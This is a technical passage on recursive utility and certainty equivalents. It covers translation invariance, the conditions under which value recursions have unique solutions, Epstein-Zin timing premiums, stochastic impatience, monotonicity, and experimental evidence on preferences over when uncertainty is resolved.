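Like the exponential form, all optimised certainty equivalents are linked to robustness. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz write each of them as the worst average an opponent can produce by changing the probabilities, plus a penalty for the size of the change. For conditional value at risk, the opponent can multiply any probability by up to 1/τ without penalty. With τ = 0.75, the opponent raises the chance of 50 from a half to two thirds, which again gives 83.3.

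### Translation invariance and homogeneity

The next table adds 100 to both outcomes of the gamble and, separately, multiplies both by ten.

| Certainty equivalent | 50 or 150 | 150 or 250 | 500 or 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Power, γ = 2 | 75 | 187.5 | 750 |
| Exponential, θ = 0.01 | 88.0 | 188.0 | 569.3 |
| Disappointment aversion, δ = 1 | 83.3 | 183.3 | 833.3 |
| Weighted utility | 86.6 | 193.6 | 866.0 |
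| Rank-dependent, g(p) = √p | 79.3 | 179.3 | 792.9 |
| Conditional value at risk, τ = 0.75 | 83.3 | 183.3 | 833.3 |

A certainty equivalent is translation invariant if adding a sure amount k to every outcome raises the certainty equivalent by exactly k. It is homogeneous if multiplying every outcome by a positive number multiplies the certainty equivalent by the same number. Sub-invariance, which Sargent and Stachurski call constant-subadditivity, is weaker than translation invariance and requires only that adding a sure k ≥ 0 raise the certainty equivalent by at most k. The power form is not even sub-invariant, since adding 100 raises its value by 112.5.

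Among expected utility maximisers, only a risk-neutral agent has both translation invariance and homogeneity. With risk aversion, the power form keeps only homogeneity and the exponential form keeps only translation invariance. Outside expected utility, an agent can be risk averse and have both, as the rows for disappointment aversion, rank-dependent weights and conditional value at risk show. Every optimised certainty equivalent is translation invariant, because when every outcome rises by k, the agent can add k to η and leave the remainder unchanged.

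In *On the Existence of Certainty Equivalents of Various Relevant Types*, Alcantud and Bosi ask which preferences admit certainty equivalents with these properties. For recursive preferences, Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023) show that monotonicity over whole consumption plans implies translation invariance.

### Three senses of "normalisation"

In work on these models, "normalisation" can mean three things: the rule that a sure amount k is worth k, the choice of weights that makes a constant stream worth its own level, and the choice of zero and scale for rewards.

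Because μ leaves sure amounts unchanged, only the time aggregator W matters when there is no risk, as Backus, Routledge and Zin (2005) note in *Recursive Preferences*. This rule is a convention when representing given preferences, because one can put V on another scale and adjust μ and W to match. But breaking the rule without adjusting W changes behaviour. An agent with β = 0.9 that uses nine tenths of the mean as its μ discounts a sure future value by a factor of 0.81, which an observer would take for impatience. Terminology varies between fields. Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, use "normalization" only for the requirement that a sure zero is worth zero, and call the requirement for every other sure amount "consistency".

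With weights 1 − β and β, the Epstein-Zin recursion gives a constant stream of 100 per period a value of 100. If the weights are 1 and β instead, with β = 0.9, the same stream has a value of 10,000 at ρ = 0.5 and 10 at ρ = 2. Because the power form is homogeneous, this change multiplies every value by the same constant and leaves the agent's choices unchanged.

With the exponential form, the weights do affect choices. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow determines whether the agent receives a reward of 50 or 150 in every period from then on, with β = 0.9 and θ = 0.01. If today's reward has weight 1, tomorrow's value is 500 or 1,500 and its certainty equivalent is 569.3, the same as a steady 56.9 per period. If today's reward has weight 1 − β, tomorrow's value is 50 or 150 and the steady equivalent is 88.0. The two versions give the same preferences only if θ is ten times as large in the second.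 A published value of θ is therefore hard to interpret without the weights used with it.

### Shifting and rescaling rewards

For an agent that maximises expected discounted reward over an infinite horizon, the zero point and scale of rewards are conventions. Replacing every reward r by ar + b, where a > 0, changes each policy's value from V to aV + b/(1 − β), where β is the discount factor, and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

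The shift b is harmless only if the agent cannot influence how long the rewards continue. Suppose it can receive a reward of −5 once and stop, or a reward of −1 in every period for ever. With β = 0.9 the discounted totals are −5 and −10, so it stops. Adding 1 to the reward in every period while the agent is active changes the totals to −4 and 0, so it continues. The choice changes without any risk or risk aversion.

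With the exponential form, as already noted for risk-sensitive preferences, the scale matters too. Here is how much, for θ = 0.5 and an equal chance of nothing or a prize:

| Prize | Mean | Certainty equivalent | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 1.37 | 27% |
| 100 | 50 | 1.39 | 3% |

The value never exceeds (log 2)/θ, about 1.39, however large the prize. If the prize is one dollar and the designer records rewards in dollars, the agent values the gamble at 44 cents. If the designer records them in cents, the prize is 100 and the agent values the same gamble at 1.39 cents.

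Changes of reward scale are routine in machine learning. Mortensen and Talebi, for example, assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Converting rewards from another scale to this one makes no difference to an agent that uses the mean or conditional value at risk, but with the exponential form it changes the agent's attitude to risk unless θ changes too.

The power form has the opposite weakness. Its attitude to risk changes when rewards are shifted, but not when they are rescaled. At γ = 2, the certainty equivalent of the gamble of 50 or 150 is 25 below its mean. Adding 100 to both outcomes reduces that gap to 12.5, which can reverse a choice. The agent prefers a sure 80 to the original gamble, worth 75, but when every amount rises by 100, it prefers the gamble, worth 187.5, to a sure 180. Subtracting 40 from the original outcomes instead leaves 10 and 110, and the gap grows to 41.7.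 The formula does not work with negative outcomes, so a designer whose rewards include penalties has to choose a shift before using it, and that choice partly determines how risk averse the agent will be.

The choice of zero also affects what an observer infers. Suppose 75 is the least an agent will accept in exchange for the gamble of 50 or 150. An observer who counts only the winnings infers that γ = 2. But if the agent already has 100 and cares about its total wealth, it is treating a gamble of 150 or 250 as equal to a sure 175, which requires a γ of about 4.5. The two estimates differ only because the observer makes different assumptions about what the agent counts.

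### When the recursion is a contraction

Sargent and Stachurski show that translation invariance, or just sub-invariance, guarantees a unique solution to the recursion when the aggregator adds today's reward to β times μ. Take two guesses v and w at the value function that differ by at most d in any state. Then v is nowhere larger than w + d, and so

$$\mu(v)\ \le\ \mu(w+d)\ \le\ \mu(w)+d$$

The first step uses monotonicity and the second uses sub-invariance. Exchanging v and w gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two certainty equivalents differ by at most d. The aggregator multiplies them by β, so the updated guesses differ by at most βd. Choosing the best action does not widen this gap, because each action's value changes by at most βd.

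A contraction is a map that shrinks the distance between any two points by at least a constant factor. It has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updating converges to it from any starting guess. With β = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 passes.

The argument covers all finite optimised certainty equivalents, including the exponential form and conditional value at risk. It also covers disappointment aversion and rank-dependent weights when they have no utility curve. Mortensen and Talebi use the contraction property to compute optimal values for recursive optimised certainty equivalents, but show that learning these values from samples requires φ to be finite everywhere.

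The discount factor need not be below 1 in every state. Suppose the agent alternates between a state with a discount factor of 1.2 and one with 0.7, and gets a reward of 1 each period. One pass of value iteration can widen the gap between two estimates of the values, but two passes multiply it by 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84, so the estimates converge to 13.75 in the first state and 10.625 in the second. Sargent and Stachurski's general condition for a risk-neutral agent applies to this long-run factor, not to the discount factor in any one state.

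### Uniqueness without a contraction

Under the power form, adding the same amount to every outcome can raise the certainty equivalent by more than that amount. With γ = 2, an equal chance of 1 or 1,000 is worth just under 2. Adding 1 to both outcomes raises the value by 1.99, to 3.99. Even after applying a discount factor of 0.9, the increase is still more than 1. Ren and Stachurski observe that the contraction condition fails for most of the recursive models that economists routinely use.

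The uniqueness proof for Epstein-Zin preferences relied instead on the shape of the recursion. In a problem with one state, a solution is a point where the curve of updated values crosses the 45-degree line. An increasing concave curve that starts above the line and ends below it crosses it exactly once. Sargent and Stachurski illustrate this with a rescaled Epstein-Zin recursion:

$$F(v) = \big(0.5 + 0.5\,v^{1/5}\big)^5$$

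The equation's only solution is v = 1. The guesses 0 and 0.00001 lead to 0.031 and 0.050 after one pass, so the gap between them grows by a factor of about 1,900. Both sequences still converge to 1.

The convergence is easier to see in ratios. The guess of 0.00001 is too small by a factor of 100,000, which falls to 20 after one pass, 3.6 after two and 1.8 after three. Homogeneity prevents the certainty equivalent from widening ratios, just as sub-invariance prevents it from widening differences. If one guess is at most twice another in every state, its certainty equivalent is also at most twice as large. The aggregator then reduces the ratio, because today's consumption is the same for both guesses. *Unique solutions for stochastic recursive utilities* (Marinacci and Montrucchio, 2010) introduced the class of Thompson aggregators to obtain unique solutions that attract every starting guess.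 The class is named after a measure of distance based on ratios.

The starting guess should be positive. When ρ is above 1, a value of zero at every date also satisfies the Epstein-Zin recursion, whatever the agent consumes. At ρ = 2, for instance, W is a weighted harmonic mean, which is zero if either of its arguments is zero. A computation that starts from a table of zeros, as is common with discounted rewards, would therefore stay at zero.

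For the convex problems that Ren and Stachurski study, the error after n passes is at most a constant times λⁿ, for some λ below 1. Convergence is therefore still geometric, but β alone no longer gives its rate.

### Growing consumption

With finitely many states and bounded consumption, β < 1 is enough for the standard Epstein-Zin recursion. Economists usually let consumption grow without limit, and then a solution may not exist. The simplest case is one in which consumption grows by a random factor each period, drawn from the same distribution independently of the past. Let M be the power certainty equivalent of that factor. Since everything is homogeneous, one can look for a value of the form V = kC, where C is current consumption. Substituting this into the recursion gives

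$$k^{1-\rho} = (1-\beta) + \beta\,(kM)^{1-\rho}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k^{1-\rho} = \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta M^{1-\rho}}$$

A positive, finite k exists only if $\Lambda = \beta M^{1-\rho}$ is below 1.

Suppose consumption rises by 10 per cent or falls by 5 per cent with equal chances, and β = 0.995. At γ = 2, M is 1.0195:

| γ | ρ | Λ | Does a value exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.005 | no |
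| 2 | 2 | 0.976 | yes |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.995 | yes |

In the first row, the agent is so patient and so willing to substitute over time that the future adds value without limit. Raising γ to 10 lowers M to just below 1 and makes the value finite, so risk aversion can determine whether the model is well defined. When ρ is above 1, the problem arises when M is too low. With ρ = 2, Λ equals β/M, and if M falls below β, the only remaining solution is zero.

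Borovička and Stachurski (2017), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utilities*, extend this kind of test to growth that depends on a changing state of the economy. M then becomes a long-run growth factor, which averages over all paths that consumption might take:

$$M = \lim_{n\to\infty}\Big(\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\frac{C_n}{C_0}\Big)^{1-\gamma}\Big]\Big)^{\frac{1}{n(1-\gamma)}}$$

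O'Neil (2020) explains in *Existence and Uniqueness of Recursive Utility Models in L_p* that this is an advance because earlier conditions required consumption growth to stay within fixed bounds, which excludes most models of asset prices. He proves a version of the test for agents whose taste for present consumption varies randomly. When the state stays in a compact set, a unique solution exists if and only if Λ < 1, and iteration converges to it from any positive guess. If Λ is 1 or more, there is no solution.

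Less is settled when the state is unbounded. *Existence and uniqueness of recursive utilities without boundedness* (2020) compares the available results and adds new ones. For one range of preference parameters, the results establish that a solution exists but not that it is unique.

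## Consequences of separating time preference from risk aversion

Even when a recursive value function exists and is unique, it can lead to choices that look strange. When γ and ρ differ, an agent may give up reward for information it cannot use, react strongly to risks that persist, pair large prizes with late dates, or choose a plan that does worse than another whatever happens. All four effects disappear when γ = ρ, so they are side effects of the separation.

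### Paying for early news

The earlier agent, with β = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 and γ = 2, consumes 100 at date 1 and either 50 or 150 at date 2, depending on a fair coin. Combining the dates in two different orders gave the prospect's value at date 0 as 87.1 if the agent will see the coin at date 2, and 91.7 if it will see the coin at date 1. The agent would therefore give up about 5 per cent of its consumption at both dates to see the coin a period earlier, although it cannot act on what it learns.

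For small risks, one can work out where this premium comes from. Let σ be the standard deviation of date-2 consumption as a fraction of its mean, and let that mean equal date-1 consumption. Late news costs the agent about ½βγσ², which is the usual charge for risk multiplied by the weight on date 2. With early news, the agent combines the risky amount with the sure 100 before it takes the certainty equivalent. The gamble is then smaller, and risk aversion costs only ½β²γσ², but the agent also dislikes the uneven paths, which costs ½β(1−β)ρσ². The difference between late and early news is

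$$\tfrac12\,\beta(1-\beta)(\gamma-\rho)\,\sigma^2$$

In the example, σ is 0.5 and the formula gives 4.7 per cent, close to the exact figure. The sign of this percentage depends on γ − ρ. An agent with γ = 0.5 and ρ = 2 would give up 5.3 per cent of its consumption to avoid seeing the coin early.

A premium of 5 per cent for a very large gamble may not seem alarming. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, calculated it for the parameters that economists use to explain asset prices. They define the timing premium as the fraction of present and future consumption that an agent would give up to have all its consumption risk resolved next month. Their main case is Bansal and Yaron's long-run risk model, in which expected consumption growth drifts slowly up and down:

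| Growth process and elasticity of substitution | γ = 7.5 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility, elasticity 1 | 20% | 27% |
| Constant volatility, elasticity 1.5 | 23% | 29% |
| Changing volatility, elasticity 1.5 | 24% | 31% |

When the elasticity is 1 and volatility is constant, there is an exact formula. Monthly log growth is $m + x_t$ plus noise with standard deviation σ. The drift follows $x_{t+1} = a x_t$ plus noise with standard deviation κσ. If the drift starts at zero, the premium is

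$$\pi = 1-\exp\Big\{-\frac{\gamma-1}{2}\cdot\frac{\beta^2\sigma^2}{1-\beta^2}\Big[1+\Big(\frac{\kappa\beta}{1-\beta a}\Big)^2\Big]\Big\}$$

With β = 0.998, σ = 0.0078, a = 0.979 and κ = 0.044, the square bracket is about 4.7, compared with 1 without the drift. A tiny shock to expected growth matters this much because it alters consumption for years. Epstein and colleagues report premiums of only 7 to 10 per cent when growth in each period is independent of the past. In models of rare economic disasters, the premium is around 20 per cent if disasters are independent and around 40 per cent if the risk of disaster persists.

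Their case against these parameters rests on introspection. They suggest that few people would give up a quarter of their lifetime consumption for information with no practical use. This thought experiment is easy to misjudge because early news about income helps people decide how much to save, whereas the model concerns news about consumption itself, once all such decisions have been made.

Kreps and Porteus suggested one defence, that early news may help the agent with plans the model omits. Epstein and colleagues find this plausible in principle but want a concrete story that could produce a premium of this size. They reject another defence, that early news relieves anxiety. If waiting makes a gamble worse, a person's willingness to bear it should change as its resolution approaches, which is a form of time inconsistency. Recursive utility excludes that pattern, so its timing premium cannot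 measure anxiety.

Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, argues that a rational decision maker should never pay for useless information. He proves that if the decision maker also has a constant attitude to risk over time, and an aversion to risk that goes beyond the dislike of uneven consumption, this principle rules out pure time preference, so the discount factor β must equal 1.

An agent with risk-sensitive preferences can prefer to learn the outcome of a gamble earlier, even when the news doesn't change the payoffs. Suppose the risk-aversion parameter θ is 0.01, the discount factor β is 0.9, and the agent receives a utility of 50 or 150 at date 2 with equal probability. If the news comes at date 1, the agent first discounts the outcomes to 45 and 135, and their certainty equivalent is 80.2. If the news comes at date 2, the agent discounts the certainty equivalent of the full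 gamble, 88.0, and gets 79.2. The first value is higher because discounting first shrinks the gamble, and risk aversion takes away a smaller share of a smaller gamble's expected value. Using a θ of 0.009 at date 2 would close the gap, but the agent would then treat the same gamble differently at different dates. The gap also disappears when β = 1, because discounting then leaves the gamble unchanged.

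Traeger concludes that decision makers should not discount future utility just because it comes later. In his model, they still give less weight to expected future utility as uncertainty about it grows. His planning horizon is finite, which avoids the infinite sums that would arise without time discounting (β = 1). Someone who is sure that β should be below 1 could instead use the theorem to argue for accepting a small timing premium.

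### Risks that persist

The contrast between the recruit's two pay schemes also appears with only two dates. For the same agent, a single coin flip at date 1 that sets consumption at 50 or 150 for both dates is worth 75, while a separate flip at each date is worth about 79.0. If ρ = γ = 2 instead, both are worth 75.

Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, calls a dislike of persistent risks correlation aversion. He points out that persistence has two opposite effects on an agent that likes early news. It removes the chance that good and bad dates will offset each other, but the first outcome now reveals something about the next. Splitting the change from fresh coins to a single coin into two steps separates these effects:

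| Prospect | Value at ρ = 0.5, γ = 2 |
|---|---|
| Fresh coins, the agent sees each at its own date | 79.0 |
| Fresh coins, the agent sees both at date 1 | 83.2 |
| One coin for both dates | 75.0 |

Early news adds about 4, and the loss of hedging then takes away about 8.

Stanca's main theorem gives conditions under which the hedging effect always outweighs the taste for early news. Let $V_t = u(c_t) + \beta\,h^{-1}(\mathbb{E}_t h(V_{t+1}))$, where h captures the extra attitude to risk. An agent likes early news when its absolute risk aversion, $-h''(x)/h'(x)$, falls fast enough as x rises, because sure utility from other dates then makes it less averse to the gamble. Stanca proves that if h makes the agent like early news at every β, then the agent is correlation averse for all β and u if and only if h is concave and relative risk aversion, $-x\,h''(x)/h'(x)$, never falls as x rises. The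 condition on relative risk aversion limits how quickly absolute risk aversion can fall, and so limits the taste for early news. Risk-sensitive preferences satisfy both conditions, as do Epstein-Zin preferences with γ above ρ and an elasticity above 1.

Correlation aversion may not be a fault. A society in which a child's income depends heavily on the parents' income has persistent risks, and many people would pay something to reduce them. In an income tax model that Stanca adapts, raising the persistence of innate ability from 0 to 0.6 raises the best rate of progressivity only from 33 to 35 per cent under discounted expected utility. With recursive preferences and γ = 10, the rate rises from about 45 to 52 per cent.

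The size of the effect in models of asset prices is again a problem. Stanca defines a persistence premium as the fraction of wealth that an agent would give up to remove all persistence from consumption growth. In the long-run risk model with an elasticity of 1, the premium is 30 per cent at γ = 7.5 and about 40 per cent at γ = 10. Rohde and Yu (2024) measured in an experiment how much less people value a persistent risk than an independent one, and Stanca needs a γ of only about 1 to 1.2 to match their results.

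Stanca argues that the Epstein-Zin form ties correlation aversion too closely to the taste for news. A higher γ increases both, and the extra taste for news partly cancels the extra dislike of persistence. Economists then need a very high γ to explain why investors demand such large returns on shares. Stanca proposes adding a constant b to utility before applying the power function in h. With b = 0, the agent has Epstein-Zin preferences. A positive b allows strong risk aversion with a weak taste for news, and he finds that this version can match the experiment. However, it adds a parameter to estimate and separates the two attitudes only partly.

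### Stochastic impatience

A fair coin will decide whether a person's consumption rises permanently from today or from next year. The person can choose a 20 per cent rise if it starts today and a 10 per cent rise if it starts next year, or the reverse. Both options have the same odds, dates and sizes, so an impatient person might be expected to prefer the larger rise on the earlier date. Dillenberger, Gottlieb and Ortoleva (2025), in *Stochastic impatience and the separation of time and risk preferences*, call this preference stochastic impatience. Under discounted expected utility, it holds whenever later dates get no more weight than earlier ones.

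Risk aversion instead favors attaching the larger rise to next year. Getting the larger rise today is the best of the four possible outcomes, and getting the smaller one next year is the worst. Attaching the larger rise to today puts the best and worst outcomes in the same gamble, while the opposite pairing combines the two middle outcomes.

Larger prizes make the conflict visible in the running example. An agent with β = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 consumes 100 per period, and a coin will raise this for ever to 200 or 900:

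| Pairing | Possible values | Worth at γ = 0.5 | Worth at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 from today, or 200 from next period | 900 or 145.7 | 442.5 | 250.8 |
| 200 from today, or 900 from next period | 200 or 400 | 291.4 | 266.7 |

At γ = 0.5, where the agent maximises discounted expected utility, it attaches the 900 to today. At γ = 2, it prefers to attach the 900 to the later date, although it is just as impatient about sure payments.

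Dillenberger and colleagues prove that, when neither γ nor ρ equals 1, an Epstein-Zin agent satisfies stochastic impatience in all such choices if and only if

$$1>\gamma\ge\rho \qquad\text{or}\qquad 1<\gamma\le\rho$$

So γ can be higher than ρ only if both are below 1. Every application they know of uses a γ above both 1 and ρ. With the parameters of four well-known papers, which set γ between 9 and 10, the agent fails even the original choice between rises of 10 and 20 per cent. With a lower γ, the agent fails only when the prizes are bigger. With Barro's γ of 4, for example, rises of 35 and 40 per cent are enough.

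A very low γ also causes stochastic impatience to fail, this time for cuts in consumption. For cuts, stochastic impatience requires the agent to attach the larger one to the later date. An agent with γ far enough below ρ likes spread in its lifetime utility, and may attach the larger cut to today to increase that spread.

Risk-sensitive agents satisfy the condition only if the gap between the highest and lowest possible period utility is at most $-\log\beta/(\theta\beta)$. With β = 0.9 and θ = 0.01 the limit is 11.7, so an agent whose rewards range from 50 to 150 will violate the condition in some cases. Logarithmic utility is unbounded above and below when consumption can take any positive value, so it always violates the condition for some prizes.

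The result extends well beyond these two models. If an agent ranks sure paths by discounted utility and follows expected utility when it faces lotteries over whole paths, it must maximise the expectation of some increasing function of discounted utility. Changing the curvature of that function changes the agent's risk aversion without changing its ranking of sure paths, but Dillenberger and colleagues show that making the function too concave or too convex violates stochastic impatience. Giving up expected utility does not necessarily prevent violations. In continuous time, they also find them under disappointment aversion and under probability weights that produce a similar dislike of small risks. Selden's model satisfies stochastic impatience but is not time consistent.

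An agent that violates stochastic impatience by attaching 900 to the later date gives up some discounted utility on average in return for protection against the worst outcome, as people do when they buy insurance. Evidence about human preferences is mixed. Dillenberger and colleagues cite an experiment by Lanier and others that supports stochastic impatience, but they also cite their own earlier experiment with DeJarnette on prizes of fixed size that arrive at random dates. With β = 0.9, discounted expected utility gives a weight of 0.8145 to a prize that is equally likely to arrive after one or three periods, and 0.81 to one that arrives after exactly two, so the agent should prefer the random date. Most subjects did not show this preference, and in a broad class of models anyone without it violates stochastic impatience.

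Someone who wants to keep stochastic impatience can question the high values of γ, which economists infer from people's reluctance to hold shares. That reluctance could also come from doubts about the probabilities, mistaken beliefs or inertia, and a model that includes these causes may need much less risk aversion. Stochastic impatience concerns gambles with known odds, so doubts about probabilities do not affect it.

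### Monotonicity over whole plans

An agent violates monotonicity if it chooses one plan over another even though, in every possible state of the world, it would rank the resulting consumption paths the other way. This sounds like a mistake that no sensible agent would make, but the agent from the earlier examples makes it. In both of the following plans, a coin at date 2 decides that date's consumption:

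| Plan | Value if tails is known in advance | Value if heads is known in advance | Value if the coin is unknown until date 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at date 1, then 50 or 150 | 72.9 | 123.7 | 87.1 |
| 25 at date 1, then 140 or 290 | 70.8 | 121.3 | 87.8 |

The agent chooses the plan that starts with 25, even though the plan that starts with 100 gives a better path whichever way the coin falls. At ρ = 0.5, the agent ranks sure paths by the sum of the square roots of consumption. Starting with 25 instead of 100 shifts utility from date 1 to date 2, where it raises both outcomes of the gamble. Under the power form, the agent is less averse to a given gap between outcomes when both are higher, so the gamble's value to the agent rises by more than date 1 utility falls.

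The example also suggests a general proof. Take any recursion of the form $V = u(c) + \beta\mu(X)$, where X is tomorrow's uncertain value. Lower today's utility by βk and raise tomorrow's value by k in every state. Total discounted utility is the same as before in each state, so a monotone agent must be indifferent to the change:

$$u(c)+\beta\mu(X) \;=\; u(c)-\beta k+\beta\mu(X+k)$$

Cancelling u(c) and dividing by β leaves μ(X + k) = μ(X) + k, which is translation invariance.

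Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, identify which recursive preferences are monotone when the agent faces known probabilities over an infinite horizon. These include risk-sensitive preferences and those with Uzawa's variable discount factor, but not common versions of Epstein-Zin preferences.

Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2026), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, study agents that do not know the probabilities. They assume that the agent ranks sure paths by discounted utility. They consider two certainty equivalents, $I_0$, which applies at the start to discounted utility over the whole future, and $I_{+1}$, which applies inside the recursion to the next period's value. Monotonicity guarantees that $I_0$ exists, because it lets the agent judge a plan by its discounted utility in each state.

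The next step in their proof uses stationarity, which requires that the agent's ranking of two plans stay the same when both are delayed by one period and preceded by the same sure consumption. In terms of utility, this adds a constant to both plans, and Marinacci and colleagues derive from it that $I_0$ is translation invariant. Time consistency then links $I_0$ to $I_{+1}$, just as the law of iterated expectations links today's average to tomorrow's, so $I_{+1}$ is also translation invariant.

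In a recursive model, monotonicity prevents the agent's aversion to uncertainty from depending on how well off it is. A rich agent and a poor one with the same preferences must give up the same amount of utility to avoid a given uncertain change in utility. Marinacci and colleagues show that if the agent also likes to hedge, it must evaluate each plan by the minimum, over possible probability models, of the plan's expected value plus a penalty for implausible models. A model in which aversion to uncertainty declines with welfare must weaken monotonicity or give up recursion.

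A defender of Epstein-Zin preferences can object that the middle columns of the table describe an agent that knows in advance how the coin will land, but the agent doesn't know this when it chooses. The agent also never regrets its choice, because the plan it prefers, which starts with 25 at date 1, leaves it with more to consume at date 2 however the coin lands. A critic can answer that a friend who had already seen the coin land would recommend the other plan whatever the result, and that the agent knows this when it chooses.

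An agent can satisfy monotonicity without satisfying stochastic impatience, and vice versa. Dillenberger and colleagues note that risk-sensitive agents are always monotone but fail stochastic impatience when utility varies widely. An Epstein-Zin agent with ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.8 satisfies stochastic impatience but violates monotonicity.

### Consistency, separation and indifference to timing together

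An investor with Selden's preferences has fully separate time preference and risk aversion and is indifferent to when uncertainty resolves, but is not time consistent in general. When the functions for time and risk are both power functions, the investor keeps to its plans if the certainty equivalent return is the same in every situation at a given date, as noted earlier. Kubler and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary.

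Under this condition, news changes how much wealth the investor has, but not how well each unit of wealth can grow. The investor therefore holds the same mix of assets on every branch of the tree, and its problem reduces to one with a single sure path, where discounted utility is time consistent. The condition restricts market returns as well as tastes, so the same investor can be time consistent at some asset prices and inconsistent at others.

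Selden's investor and the Epstein-Zin investor then choose alike because they assign the same utility to every plan that the market offers, even though they disagree about early and late news. Kubler and colleagues conclude that if consumption growth is independent from period to period, Selden's preferences generate exactly the same asset returns as Epstein-Zin preferences for any γ and ρ, without any timing premium. One could not tell from returns in such an economy whether investors care about the timing of news.

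This answer to Epstein and colleagues covers independent growth, which gave premiums of 7 to 10 per cent. It does not cover persistent growth, where their objection is stronger because the premiums were 20 to 31 per cent. Kubler and colleagues leave for future work the question of how to price assets when their condition fails.

### Experiments on human subjects

A direct test of recursive utility has to control consumption, because early news about money is useful. Meissner and Pfeiffer (2016), in *I Want to Know it Now*, did this in the laboratory, using lotteries to determine how much time subjects would spend on YouTube and how much on a tedious task at different times. Subjects' choices implied that they would give up about 4 per cent of their total consumption on average to learn the outcome sooner. In a later draft, *Measuring Preferences Over the Temporal Resolution of Consumption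 Uncertainty*, Meissner and Pfeiffer (2017) put the average at 4.52 per cent and attributed it mainly to a minority with a strong taste for early news. The published version, under the same title, gives around 5 per cent.

These averages are far below the premiums in the long-run risk model, but the two are hard to compare because the theoretical premium grows with the variance and persistence of the risk, and a laboratory session involves small risks over a short time. A sharper test compares each person's premium with the one the Epstein-Zin formula predicts, which the experimenters calculated from separate measures of the person's attitudes to time and risk. According to Kubler and colleagues' summary, roughly 40 per cent of subjects were indifferent to timing, and the predicted and measured premiums were negatively correlated. The formula predicts that people whose γ exceeded their ρ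 by more would pay more for early news, but if anything they paid less.

An older questionnaire study also found a poor fit. Wada and Oda (2004), in *Separation of Intertemporal Substitution and Time Preference Rate from Risk Aversion*, asked students at two Japanese universities to choose between hypothetical meal tickets. One question offered 80,000 yen in each of three years, or the same total in a falling or rising sequence, and about 55 per cent chose the equal amounts. Other questions offered a sure ticket or a 50 per cent chance of one worth twice as much. Wada and Oda used the answers to estimate each student's discount factor, attitude to uneven sequences and risk aversion, then tested whether these estimates fitted the student's choices between a sure ticket this year and a lottery next year. The theory passed this test for 31.2 per cent of the risk-averse students at one university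 and 36.8 per cent at the other.

That study is weak evidence against the theory, because the tickets were imaginary and the students' payment, if any, did not depend on their answers. The lotteries also had a chance of paying nothing, and the power form values any such lottery at zero when γ is 1 or more, so the answers cannot be used to distinguish a γ of 2 from a γ of 10.

People's preferences about receiving information may also depend on features that recursive utility leaves out. *The Resolution of Uncertainty in the Value and Probability Domains* (2024) reports an experiment in which subjects chose between learning an outcome gradually and learning it all at once. Most wanted to learn an uncertain amount gradually but an uncertain probability all at once, for both gains and losses. In the framework of Kreps and Porteus, it should make no difference which of the two is uncertain. The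 experimenters explain the result by what they call process utility: people care about how they take in information as well as when it arrives.

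## Consistency over time without expected utility

An Epstein-Zin agent carries out its plans because it takes the certainty equivalent of one period's uncertainty at a time. Other agents that don't maximize expected utility may drop a plan partway through, even when everything has gone as they hoped.

Suppose an agent counts money at face value but distorts probabilities. It weights an 80 per cent chance of a prize at 0.6, a 25 per cent chance at 0.29 and a 20 per cent chance at 0.26. These are roughly the weights given by a formula that Tversky and Kahneman (1992) fitted to people's choices. The agent therefore prefers a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, which it values at 0.26 × 4,000 = 1,040, to a 25 per cent chance of 3,000, which it values at 0.29 × 3,000 = 870.

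Suppose the game now has two stages. The first is a draw with a 75 per cent chance of ending the game with nothing. An agent that survives the draw can take a sure 3,000 or an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. At the start, these options are again a 25 per cent chance of 3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of 4,000, so the agent plans to gamble. But once it has survived the draw, the gamble is worth only 0.6 × 4,000 = 2,400, so it takes the 3,000, which is the prospect it ranked lower at the start.

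The agent chooses the larger prize whenever the weight on it is more than three quarters of the weight on the smaller one. The ratio of the weights is 0.26/0.29, or about 0.9, before the draw and 0.6 afterwards, while the ratio of the true probabilities is 0.8 at both points. Prelec notes in *The Probability Weighting Function* that Kahneman and Tversky used weights of this kind in *Prospect Theory* (1979) to explain why people's choices can reverse when both probabilities shrink in the same proportion.

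### Machina's defence

The argument that an agent is irrational if its preferences violate expected utility rests on three premises. Reduction means that only the overall probability of each outcome matters to the agent. Consequentialism means that the agent chooses at each point as if the decision tree began there. Dynamic consistency means that the agent later does what it planned to do.

Consequentialism, dynamic consistency and reduction together imply expected utility. Suppose the agent prefers gamble F to gamble G, and a draw will give it a choice between them with probability p and a third gamble H otherwise. By consequentialism, it would choose F if it reached that choice, whatever p and H were. By dynamic consistency, it prefers the plan of choosing F before the draw takes place. By reduction, it therefore prefers a gamble that gives F with probability p and H otherwise to one that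 gives G with probability p and H otherwise. This is the mixing condition that separates expected utility from rival theories. Hammond argues from consequences alone, requiring that they explain behaviour in every finite decision tree and in every remaining part of one. He also needs a continuity axiom to complete the derivation.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejected consequentialism. An agent that does not maximize expected utility cares about how outcomes in different events combine, so it has no reason to treat a risk it has borne as irrelevant once the risk is over. According to Epstein, Machina supported this with an analogy to choice over time without uncertainty. Someone who had fish for lunch may not want it again for dinner, and nobody would insist that they choose dinner as though lunch had never happened.

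Machina's agent continues to judge its options as parts of the original gamble. After surviving the draw, it still compares 1,040 with 870, so it gambles as planned. An agent with the same tastes that faces the same two options without an earlier draw takes the sure 3,000. The difference may reflect the first agent's relief at having survived.

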